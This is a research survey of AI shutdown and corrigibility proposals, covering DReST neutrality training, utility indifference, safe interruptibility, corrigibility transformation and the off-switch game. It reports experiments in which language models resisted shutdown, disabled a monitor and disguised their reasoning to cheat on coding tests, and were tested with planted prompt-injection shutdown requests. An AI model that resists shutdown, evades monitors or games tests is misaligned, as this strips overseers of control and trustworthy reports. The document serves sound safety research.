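Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any series of more than one mini-episode, any policy that maximizes expected DReST reward collects as many coins as possible at each length and chooses every available length with equal probability. The claim about coins is easier to prove. The discount is always positive, so collecting more coins at a given length always earns more reward.

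The proof that equal probabilities are best starts with a policy that favours one length over another. It then makes those two lengths equally likely in the last mini-episode only, then in the last two, and so on back to the first. Each change raises the expected reward. An agent that can't tell mini-episodes apart could not follow the intermediate policies, but it can follow the final one, because the two lengths are equally likely in every mini-episode.

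### What each term does

Subtracting (i − 1)/k keeps later mini-episodes from counting for less than earlier ones. Without it, even an agent that chose lengths at random would earn less and less as the series went on, because it would have used every length many times. By mini-episode 32, a perfect run would earn it about 0.20 on average, compared with about 1.04 under the actual formula.

The constant λ sets how strongly the reward function penalizes repetition. Cullen and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 0.99 with series of 4 to 64 mini-episodes, and found that the two settings have to be balanced. With λ at 0.99 and four mini-episodes, always choosing the same length reduces the agent's reward by less than 1%, so it has little incentive to vary. With λ at 0.5 and 64 mini-episodes, an agent that chose one length 63 times and then switched would earn about three billion times the normal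 reward for the last mini-episode, and rewards that extreme make training unstable. Cullen and colleagues chose a λ of 0.9 and 32 mini-episodes for their grid agents.

Dividing by m removes the advantage that the plain coin reward gives longer runs. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, the best short run earns 2/2 and the best long run earns 4/4, so both count as 1 before the discount. Without the division, always choosing the long run for four mini-episodes would earn about 14.8 and choosing at random would earn about 12.0, so the agent would learn to press the delay button every time. The division doesn't weaken the incentive to do well at a given length, because an agent that presses the button and then misses the coin still earns nothing.

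It also explains why DReST should produce gaps in preference rather than indifference. If someone replaced the coin worth 4 with one worth 400, m would also rise to 400, and the agent would still have no reason to favour the long run. Thornley and colleagues saw part of this pattern in two of their grids. In one, agents reliably took a long run worth 2 over a long run worth 1, but chose at random between the long run worth 2 and a short run worth 1. In the other, agents chose at random between a long and a short run that were both worth 1. A single agent that made all these choices would have a gap, because doubling the value of the long run wouldn't make it prefer that run to the short one. But they trained separate agents for each grid, so they did not observe all of these choices in one agent.

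Outside a toy grid, developers rarely know m, the best result an agent could achieve. Thornley and colleagues suggest estimating it from the results agents actually get, and argue that a rough estimate is enough. The arithmetic supports this when the series is long. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, with 32 mini-episodes and without dividing by m, the best policy chooses the long run only about 54% of the time, because the penalty for repetition offsets most of the difference between the coins.

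### Measuring neutrality and usefulness

Thornley and colleagues define two scores and write their names in capitals to keep them apart from the everyday ideas.

*NEUTRALITY* is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of how unpredictable a choice is. To calculate it, multiply the probability of each length by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign:

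NEUTRALITY = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

With two lengths, the score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. The maximum score increases with the number of lengths and is 2 with four lengths.

*USEFULNESS* is the average fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects at the length it chooses. For each length, this fraction is the average value the agent collects divided by the most that any policy could collect. The fractions are then averaged, weighted by how often the agent chooses each length.

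Five policies for the grid with coins worth 2 and 4 show how the scores come apart.

| Policy | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS | Average coin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the button, collect the 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Never press, collect the 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Press half the time, collect the best coin | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Press nine times in ten, collect the best coin | 0.47 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Press half the time, collect nothing after pressing | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

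An agent that never presses the button gets the maximum USEFULNESS score while collecting half the coins it could have. Thornley and colleagues accept this because a score based on total coins would be highest for an agent that always pressed the button, and they are trying to train away the preference for pressing it. Thorstad points out that the score measures performance relative to episode length, and whether this captures what users would call usefulness is disputed.

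An agent that chooses one length about 89% of the time gets a NEUTRALITY score of 0.5, even though it is closer to always choosing that length than to choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues used 0.5 as a benchmark when they trained agents without dividing by m, and the agents scored above it even when one length offered ten times as much as the other.

They argue that such a bias is harmless, because an agent that leaves the length of its run even partly to chance has no more reason than the ice cream customer to give something up for better odds. Cullen and colleagues take the same view, and when they compared training settings they gave USEFULNESS a weight of 0.7 and NEUTRALITY only 0.3. But under the behavioural definition, even an agent that chooses the long run 99 times in 100 lacks a preference, although its NEUTRALITY is only 0.08. The more often an agent chooses the long run,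 the harder it is to believe that it wouldn't give up a little to get one.

Developers could skip DReST and reward a weighted sum of the two scores directly. Cullen and colleagues consider this impractical in large environments, because calculating the scores requires working out how likely the agent's policy is to produce each possible outcome. DReST requires only a count of the lengths chosen so far and an estimate of m.

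### What counts as length for a language model

The length of a run is obvious in a grid, but when a language model works as an agent, for instance by browsing the web or writing software, developers have to decide how to measure it.

If researchers measure a run's length as the time until the shutdown signal, as Thornley does, an agent that finishes its task and then waits for an hour has a longer run than one that people shut down as soon as it finishes. This is the length that matters for safety, but most training tasks don't include a shutdown signal.

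Developers could instead count how long the model continues before it produces a stop token, the marker that ends its output. This is easy to record, but it differs from shutdown because the model produces the stop token itself. A model that is neutral about when it ends its output might still not be neutral about when people shut it down.

They could also treat the end of the task as the end of the run. DReST would then reward the model for choosing at random between finishing quickly and finishing slowly, which many users would dislike.

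Cullen and colleagues began more simply, by describing the run lengths in words. The prompt they give a language model describes a grid with two coins and a delay button, then lists five courses of action, such as pressing the button and collecting the coin worth 4. The reward function counts any answer that includes pressing the button as a long run. The ideal model chooses to press the button and collect the larger coin in half of its answers, and to collect the smaller coin without pressing the button in the other half.

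Newer prompts from the same research group mention shutdown explicitly. In one, the model has to analyse a dataset for an economist. If it chooses to be shut down after 50,000 timesteps, it can deliver an analysis that scores 5 or 3 out of 10. If it chooses 100,000 timesteps, the analysis can score 9 or 7. Dividing each score by the best score available at that length gives 1 for both the 5 and the 9, 0.6 for the 3, and about 0.78 for the 7. In both kinds of prompt, the model only states a choice and never runs for longer, so these set-ups differ considerably from an agent doing real work.

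The past is easy to hide in this setting because the model answers the same prompt 32 times without seeing its other answers. If it produces all 32 at once, they have no order, so the newer experiments average the reward over every order in which the answers could be counted. The reward then depends only on how often the model chose each length.

The researchers suggest that AI companies could use DReST with their existing training environments. A company would take environments in which the agent's actions fully determine what happens and add clear ways for the agent to affect the length of its run, such as emitting a stop token, asking for more time or spending resources to stay on. The company would then multiply its usual task reward by the DReST discount, which Thornley and colleagues say can be applied to any reward function.

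Training environments need to be predictable so that the agent chooses between runs of definite length. Experimenters have begun to test whether agents trained this way decline to make sacrifices for better odds of a long run when the length is uncertain.

The company would also have to restart each task many times from the same position and estimate the best achievable score at each length. It would have to make sure the agent couldn't see its earlier choices in saved notes or logs, which could be difficult with agents that keep a memory between tasks.

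## The case for cancelling the incentive by compensation

Developers use DReST to make an agent's preferences incomplete. An older approach keeps the preferences complete and changes what shutdown is worth to the agent. If an agent would lose 10 units of value by shutting down, its designers give it 10 units whenever someone shuts it down, so it gains nothing by resisting. Because the right amount changes with the agent's prospects, the designers recalculate the compensation as the agent acts.

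### Paying the agent what it would lose

Armstrong called his version *utility indifference*, and its main attraction is that designers don't need to understand what the agent wants. They pick a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, and wire the explosives to go off if it has a certain result. For every history that could precede the event, they shift the agent's utility in the worlds with that result so that its average equals the average in the other worlds. An agent that plans to betray its makers then has no reason to seize the detonator first, because the extra step only makes the plan more likely to fail.

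Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement because the probability of each result stays fixed. If the agent could work out that one result was impossible, the correction would require dividing zero by zero.

Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their model of shutdown. The agent has two utility functions. U_N scores its ordinary work, and U_S scores how well it shuts down. They combine the two as follows, where a is the action that the agent takes before the programmers decide whether to press the button:

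- If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is U_N.
- If someone presses it, the agent's utility is U_S + f(a).

The compensation term is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

where E means the expected value, given what follows the bar. The first part pays the agent what it would expect to get if nobody pressed the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second part takes away what it expects to get from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause one.

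Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0, so the compensation is 10. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can give up 1 to block the button, which cuts that chance to 10%.

| | Leave the button alone | Block the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses | 10 | 9 |
| Value of shutdown before compensation | 0 | 0 |
| Compensation | 10 | 9 |
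| Expected value without compensation | 5 | 8.1 |
| Expected value with compensation | **10** | 9 |

The agent blocks the button only when it gets no compensation. Blocking reduces the compensation to 9, because the compensation depends on what the agent could still achieve after spending 1 on the block. The agent then gets 9 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing from better odds of continuing. It also has no reason to spend 1 on causing a press.

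Soares and colleagues prove that this holds for any loss, however small, and any change in the odds. The compensation also matches the value of the agent's work, so if an opportunity raises that value to 20, the compensation rises to 20. Once someone has pressed the button, the compensation is the same whatever the agent does next, so the agent does what U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down.

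### An agent with no stake in its off switch

The proof that the agent won't give up anything to resist shutdown also implies, unfortunately, that it won't give up anything to make sure that shutdown works.

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose the project is worth 10 if the machinery ignores the shutdown button and 9.9 if the machinery stops on command, which takes slightly more effort to program. U_S gives a shutdown a score of 0 if the machinery stops and −100 if it keeps running. If the agent writes software that ignores the button, the compensation is 10 − (−100) = 110, so the agent ends up with 10 even if someone shuts it down. If it writes software that obeys the button, it ends up with 9.9. The agent therefore writes software that ignores the button, however large the penalty is, because the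 compensation cancels the penalty in full.

Before anyone presses the button, the agent chooses exactly as an ordinary agent would if it believed that nobody would press it. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Armstrong showed that making an agent indifferent to an event is equivalent, in a certain sense, to making it behave as if the event were certain not to happen. The agent can still have accurate beliefs, but it plans as if it will never need an off switch, and it may also arrange for bad news to trigger its shutdown, a problem that neutral agents share.

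An agent may remove its shutdown button for even a small benefit. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives the example of an agent that can reuse the button's hardware for something else. The paper considers a simple form of compensation, which gives the agent the reward it would expect to receive once it has reached the point of being shut down. Such an agent accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly lower its reward, but not if avoiding it would slightly raise its reward. The paper suggests instead giving the agent the reward it would have received by avoiding shutdown.

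Carey and Everitt (2023) prove in *Human Control* that utility indifference leads to a weak form of obedience that benefits the user, but only under several assumptions. Two of these are that the agent will still be able to obey later, whatever it does first, and that caution doesn't lower the agent's utility. Neither holds for the construction agent, because careless software leaves machinery that nobody can stop and careful software lowers the agent's utility by 0.1.

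Soares and colleagues report that Armstrong's attempt to repair this avoids the machinery problem, but that his agent still acts as if it had incorrect beliefs and so takes bad gambles. Holtman (2019) attempts another repair in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* by combining compensation with a penalty term, and claims that the resulting agent meets six requirements, including obeying the button, leaving it alone and otherwise working as usual.

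Holtman's claim requires that the agent's ordinary reward contain no incentive to tamper with the button, and that the agent be able, in the world it operates in, to act on its incentive to avoid the penalty. The builders must also take physical measures when constructing the agent, which Holtman argues make it highly likely, but not certain, that the agent will leave the button alone. So the design does answer the complaint that compensation gives an agent no reason to look after its off switch, but it relies partly on engineering outside the utility function.

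### Interruptions that leave no lesson

Compensation concerns what an agent wants, whereas Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, study what an agent learns when people keep interrupting it.

Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, an outdoor job is worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A robot that learned to disable its off switch would be making the same kind of inference.

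Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy rather than an event in its environment. When the operator interrupts, the agent follows a different rule, such as "stop moving", as if it had chosen to. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up making the choices that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

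Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns:

- *Q-learning* estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, whatever it really does next. An interruption that forces a bad next action doesn't lower the estimate, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible.
- *Sarsa* uses the action that the agent really takes next, so interruptions do lower its estimates. It is not safely interruptible, but Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple modification makes it so.
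- An idealized agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate can also be made safely interruptible. No real computer could run this agent, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent learner must come to resist interruption.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They don't cover algorithms such as REINFORCE.

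The agent also has to keep exploring, and constant interruptions could prevent that. So the proofs require the button to fail sometimes early on, and its chance of working to approach 100% over time. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient for Q-learning sets this chance to 1 − c/√n in a state that the agent has visited n times, where c is a positive constant no greater than 1. If c is 1, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. People usually want an emergency stop to work the first time, although early failures may be tolerable for a robot in a laboratory.

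Ignoring interruptions can also reduce the agent's reward. Orseau and Armstrong describe a small environment where an agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step without interruption, or try for 1 per step and risk being interrupted. With later rewards counting for less, staying put is worth 1.8 in total, while the other policy is worth less than 1.75 if interruptions are frequent enough. A safely interruptible agent still learns the other policy, because interruptions don't influence what it learns.

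### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025, describes a three-step method for rewriting almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts changes to its goal. Hudson calls these changes *updates* and counts shutdown as one of them.

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse. Every action now comes with a choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives while the agent is carrying it out. Since refusing costs nothing, the agent has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways.
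2. Reward each action immediately with a forecast. The reward is the long-run value that the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates. The agent gets the same forecast whether it refuses or accepts, and cares only about this immediate reward.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting.

In Hudson's example, a robot is heading for a target. The direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, but the robot can make a detour to press a button that disables such requests. Suppose the four possible courses of action have the values below, and the bonus is 0.1.

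| Course of action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | **10** | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | **10.1** |
| Disable requests first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot goes directly to the target and refuses to shut down. After the change, it takes the same route but accepts shutdown. The forecast preserves the robot's ability to plan, because an action whose benefits come much later still has a high forecast now.

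Hudson proves that the new goal gives an agent no incentive to avoid updates that people send through approved channels, and that performance doesn't suffer as long as nobody requests an update. The agent also has no reason to prevent people from interrupting an action. The proofs cover goals that place no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The performance result also assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent is pursuing.

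An extension covers agents that build other agents. It lets the first agent refuse updates on their behalf without penalty, but heavily penalizes it for creating any agent that doesn't accept updates as it does. This requires a list of the actions that would create such agents. Hudson doesn't fully define these actions, and suggests that for now developers could approximate the list with actions that train a neural network on an unsafe goal.

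Hudson tested the method in two grids and on language models. In the first grid, the agent could disable two sources of shutdown signals, only one of which was approved. It was meant to disable the unapproved source and accept signals from the approved one. Agents trained with the new goal did this at a high rate. Agents with ordinary rewards, extra rewards for updates or a hard-coded rule to accept approved updates almost never did.

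In the second grid, the agent earned reward for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it avoid unripe fruit. Agents with the new goal came closest to the intended behaviour, though agents given a large reward for updates did about as well. The main difference was that the latter often ignored ripe fruit beside them to trigger an update.

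The language model test used coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Hudson told three models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt described the ordinary goal of passing the tests and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% when the prompt described the rewritten goal. The models' attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat on about 92% of the tasks, as expected given the original goal.

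The language model test involved no training, so it shows that these models can follow a description of the new goal, but not that they would acquire the goal through training. The agent also needs a working option to refuse, so it is important that training succeeds in teaching the agent not to use it. Hudson thinks it is reasonable to expect a neural network to care only about immediate reward unless training teaches it otherwise, but does not claim to be certain.

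### Making shutdown the goal, or an order that outranks the task

Other designers make the agent prefer shutdown instead of balancing its incentives. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes an agent that Martin and colleagues devised in 2016. This agent gets a negative reward in every state except shutdown, which gives zero, so it shuts itself down as soon as it can. Gunter and colleagues point out that this is fairly safe but not very useful.

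In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue that the goal of being shut down can serve as a tripwire. If an agent with this goal learned how to escape human control, it would use that ability to shut itself down rather than to harm anyone. They accept that an agent without access to its own off switch might manipulate people into shutting it down, as Soares and colleagues had warned, but argue that this problem is less serious than it seems. The tripwire is most useful when the agent can reach the switch itself, and the case is harder when the agent can influence people but can't reach the switch.

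Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority. If obeying an instruction to shut down is worth 100 and the task is worth 101, an agent that compares these numbers will ignore the instruction. In their proposal, the agent first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called *non-Archimedean*, which means that no number of gains on the task can add up to the value of obeying.

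Their proposal also involves incomplete preferences, but they are the human's rather than the agent's. In their model, the agent learns what a person wants from her choices. If she must choose between options she can't compare, she may choose differently on different days and appear irrational, which weakens the agent's reason to defer to her. They therefore want the agent to allow for options she can't compare. This does not make the agent neutral about how long it runs.

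The priority has to depend on what the person says, since she wants the agent to keep running unless she tells it to stop. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence is hard to learn from data about people's preferences. Absolute priority could also cause trouble if it covers preparing for future instructions. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

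### How compensation compares with neutrality

The main approaches differ in which beliefs the agent acts as if it has, whether it has a reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working, and whether anyone knows how to train such an agent.

| Approach | The agent acts as if | Reason to keep shutdown working | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Nobody will press the button | None | None given |
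| Safe interruptibility | Nobody will interrupt it again | Not modelled | Q-learning and modified Sarsa |
| Holtman's design | Nobody will press the button | A penalty term, under certain conditions | None given |
| Corrigibility transformation | It will refuse every update | A penalty for creating unsafe agents, in the extended version | Tested in grids |
| Neutrality+ | It can't affect when it is shut down | Only if its other preferences supply one | DReST, tested in simple settings |

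Thornley objects that Armstrong's and Holtman's agents behave as if they were certain to stay on. These agents therefore have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command, and will make long-term investments even when shutdown is almost certain. He also objects that both proposals specify a utility function but give no method for training an agent to have it.

The first objection is strong against the formula of Soares and colleagues, but neutrality does better in the machinery case. Suppose that, among runs of equal length, a neutral agent rates a run 100 units worse if it leaves behind machinery that ignores the shutdown signal. Writing careful software loses the agent 0.1 units but avoids that 100-unit penalty at every possible length. The agent therefore writes the careful software, since no compensation term cancels the penalty.

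But developers still have to give the agent that preference. A neutral agent that cares only about paperclips won't repair a broken shutdown button if doing so takes resources, because it won't spend resources to change the odds of a short run. For agents that build other agents, Thornley answers that the easiest way to make a capable helper is to copy oneself, and a copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To build a helper that isn't neutral, the agent would probably have to set up a training process, which people could watch for. This is plausible for large neural networks, but the argument hardly applies to simpler software like that in the machinery.

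Hudson largely answers the objection about training, at least for compensation in a broad sense, with a procedure in which one part of a network learns the forecasts and another part learns to act on them. Hudson in turn objects that a neutral agent can perform worse because it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed.

Both approaches depend on an agent having to give something up in order to resist. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates when it can do so without giving anything up, and advises developers to make sure that disrupting the update channel always requires at least a small sacrifice. Thornley's case for neutral agents likewise relies on the assumption that resisting shutdown requires a sacrifice.

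## The case for agents that respond to shutdown requests

Compensation and neutrality both change what an agent wants before anyone tries to switch it off. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this is unnecessary, because an agent could prefer to keep running and still stop when asked, much as an employee who would like to finish a job puts it down when the manager says to. If developers could build such agents, they would not need to make them neutral about how long they run.

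Thorstad defends this view, but for a narrower problem than Thornley's. He considers only cases where an agent's actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He also replaces the shutdown button with a request, and he drops the ban on causing shutdown, because he doesn't assume it would be bad for an agent to encourage people to stop it from causing a disaster. He offers no method for building such an agent, but he claims that the existing arguments fail to show that building one would be difficult.

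### What a request changes

Under the conditions of Thornley's theorem, an agent tries either to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed or to get it pressed, depending on which outcome it prefers. Thorstad calls this preference *unconditional* because nobody has asked the agent for anything. His dog has an unconditional preference for eating the foul thing it has found, and a *conditional* preference for dropping it if told to.

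Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. He argues that a request changes two things.

One way a shutdown request can change what an agent prefers is by changing what it believes. Suppose an agent thinks that carrying on has a 99% chance of producing 10 units of value and a 1% chance of causing a disaster worth −500, while shutting down is worth 0. Carrying on is worth 4.9 on average, so the agent prefers it. Now suppose that people request a shutdown in 90% of cases where carrying on would cause a disaster and 10% of cases where it wouldn't. A request therefore raises the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster to about 8%. Carrying on is then worth about −32 on average, so the agent prefers to shut down.

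A shutdown request also changes what the agent would be doing if it tampered with the button. Thorstad accepts that, as the theorem assumes, an agent might not mind tampering in itself if nobody has asked it to stop. But after a request, tampering means disobeying, and an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences would mind that.

The point about beliefs undermines the inference from the theorem that most agents will resist when people ask them to stop. It doesn't contradict the theorem itself, which takes the agent's expectations as given and implies that the agent in the example now seeks shutdown.

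Both points hold only if the agent cares about at least some of what people care about. An agent that cares only about paperclips can learn from a shutdown request that people are unhappy, but this gives it no reason to expect fewer paperclips. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects agents like this has to argue for it. Agents may often fail to do what people want, but it is a much stronger claim that they will cause a catastrophe even after an emphatic warning.

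Thorstad's model also has a gap, because it puts the request before the agent's first move. An agent that stops only because someone asks may have a reason to avoid being asked, just as a dog that has learned what "drop it" leads to might carry its find out of earshot. *Human Control* allows for this by giving the agent two decisions, one before the human gives an instruction and one after. A well-behaved agent doesn't manipulate the human at the first decision and obeys at the second. An agent that cared about people's preferences in general would presumably do both, but to build one, developers would have to instil more than a habit of stopping on request.

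### Whether developers can rely on it

Thornley doubts this mainly because developers can't be confident of training such care reliably. As with an aversion to tampering, the care an agent learns might cover too few kinds of request, or be too weak when the agent has a lot to gain by continuing.

Thorstad answers that developers would need to train this specific aversion only if agents were otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. That is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the theorem to show that catastrophe is likely. It is a weaker objection to neutrality, which Thornley proposes only as a fallback, because people can reasonably want a fallback without first showing that they will need it.

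The two approaches can also work together. Suppose an agent cares slightly about honouring shutdown requests, so that it loses 1 unit of value by ignoring one but would gain 20 from the extra running time. An ordinary agent ignores the request. A neutral agent gives no weight to the better chance of running longer, so if ignoring the request brings no other benefit, it considers only the loss of 1 and shuts down. Thorstad objects that adding neutrality makes agents perform worse, so it is worth doing only if the care that developers can train is likely to be too weak without it.

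### An agent that gains by asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that has an incentive to let people switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action has value U to the human, which may be negative, and switching off has value 0.

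Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, later illustrated the game with an assistant called Rob, who is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60.

- If Rob books without asking, the expected value is 10.
- If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. There is a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

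Asking is better by 8 because it avoids the bookings Alice would dislike, which have a 40% chance of happening and an average value to her of −20.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the human is rational, meaning she approves the action exactly when it isn't bad for her. Waiting is then never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot doesn't need compensation for being switched off, because it takes the human's decision as evidence that the action would have been a mistake.

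This depends on the human's choice being informative. If Alice decided by tossing a coin, asking her would be worth only 5, and Rob would do better to book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child turn it off.

They also work out how reliable the human has to be. Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait, compared with the better of its other two options, is

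σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The left-hand term is large when the robot is very unsure and the human's decisions closely track what is good for her. The right-hand term is the loss the robot would expect if the switch went off at random.

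A robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants produces less value, so developers can't simply make it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss gets steeper as the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a tradeoff between a robot so certain that it has little reason to allow shutdown and one so uncertain that it is too inefficient to be useful.

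The robot's uncertainty may also shrink over time. In the game, the robot learns what the human wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

### When the answer might be wrong

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects that the result needs assumptions that real agents may not meet. The most damaging part of his argument is that Alice's answer could mislead Rob, because she might lie, deceive herself or answer strategically, or because he might mishear her.

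Neth considers a more confident Rob, who thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, so a few errors are enough to remove the advantage of asking. The table compares the two versions of Rob.

| | Less confident Rob (−40 to 60) | More confident Rob (−10 to 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 10 | **40** |
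| Ask, answer always right | 18 | 40.5 |
| Ask, answer wrong 2% of the time | 17.5 | 39.7 |
| Ask, answer wrong 10% of the time | 15.4 | 36.4 |

The confident Rob stops asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, while the less confident Rob stops once it exceeds about 31%.

Letting Rob listen to Alice before deciding doesn't stop him from booking a hotel she refuses. If her answers are wrong 2% of the time, then when she refuses the hotel, there is still about a 16% chance that she would like it. She would gain 45 on average if she likes it and lose 5 on average if she doesn't, so booking has an expected value of about 2.8. Neth points out that an agent can always value information and still not defer, because deferring also requires doing what the human decides.

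Neth accepts that overruling Alice looks acceptable when Rob has good grounds for confidence and started with sensible beliefs about what she wants. But the game was meant to protect people from designers who fail to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. If Rob started with strange beliefs, he could be confident about a much more serious and irreversible action and take it without asking.

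Neth also questions whether agents will always want to learn. The result that an agent never expects free information to make it worse off assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by conditioning. Some agents that give extra weight to the worst case will refuse free information because it might mislead them. Exact conditioning is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent should give some probability to updating incorrectly. Thornley's argument that competent agents never rule out a trajectory length also relies on conditioning, so the case for neutrality depends on similar idealized assumptions.

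*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. It proves that the AI may then have an incentive to disable its off switch, even if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose Rob knows that every other hotel is full and can't tell Alice. She might sensibly refuse the booking based on what she knows, so Rob might serve her better by making it without asking.

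These objections weaken the idea that a request will persuade an agent that it ought to stop. They don't apply to an agent that cares about honouring requests as such, since it would stop even if it thought the request was a mistake. Thorstad's case is therefore stronger when it rests on that kind of care, but Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train it.

### Models told to stop in the middle of a task

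Thorstad describes an experiment, published in 2026, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading language models a series of maths problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction."

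Google DeepMind's interpretability team then clarified the instructions further. Thorstad reports that three leading models no longer resisted when the team told them exactly how to let the shutdown happen. Nor did they resist when the team told them they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had placed much value on their own survival, that news should have made them resist more.

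Thorstad concludes that the original results provide little evidence about catastrophic cases. Nothing harmful was at stake, the study used a single task, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one model. Unclear instructions seem to explain much of the behaviour, but a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is still treating survival as a means to an end, as the theory predicts. When the instructions made clear that people wanted them to stop, these models gave priority to stopping.

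### Requests that a model can check

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tests newer models in a wider range of situations. Each test cuts off a recording of an agent at work partway through, inserts a request to shut down and asks a model to continue. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from its authorized operator. Checking matters because the request could be a *prompt injection*, which is text an outsider has planted to hijack the model.

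The 63,000 tests covered seven models and three sets of recordings, with six kinds of request at ten sampled points in each recording. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repair tasks), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents).

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they planted a shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read during its task. The model was supposed to ignore these planted requests. The table gives their results for Terminal-Bench 2.

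| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

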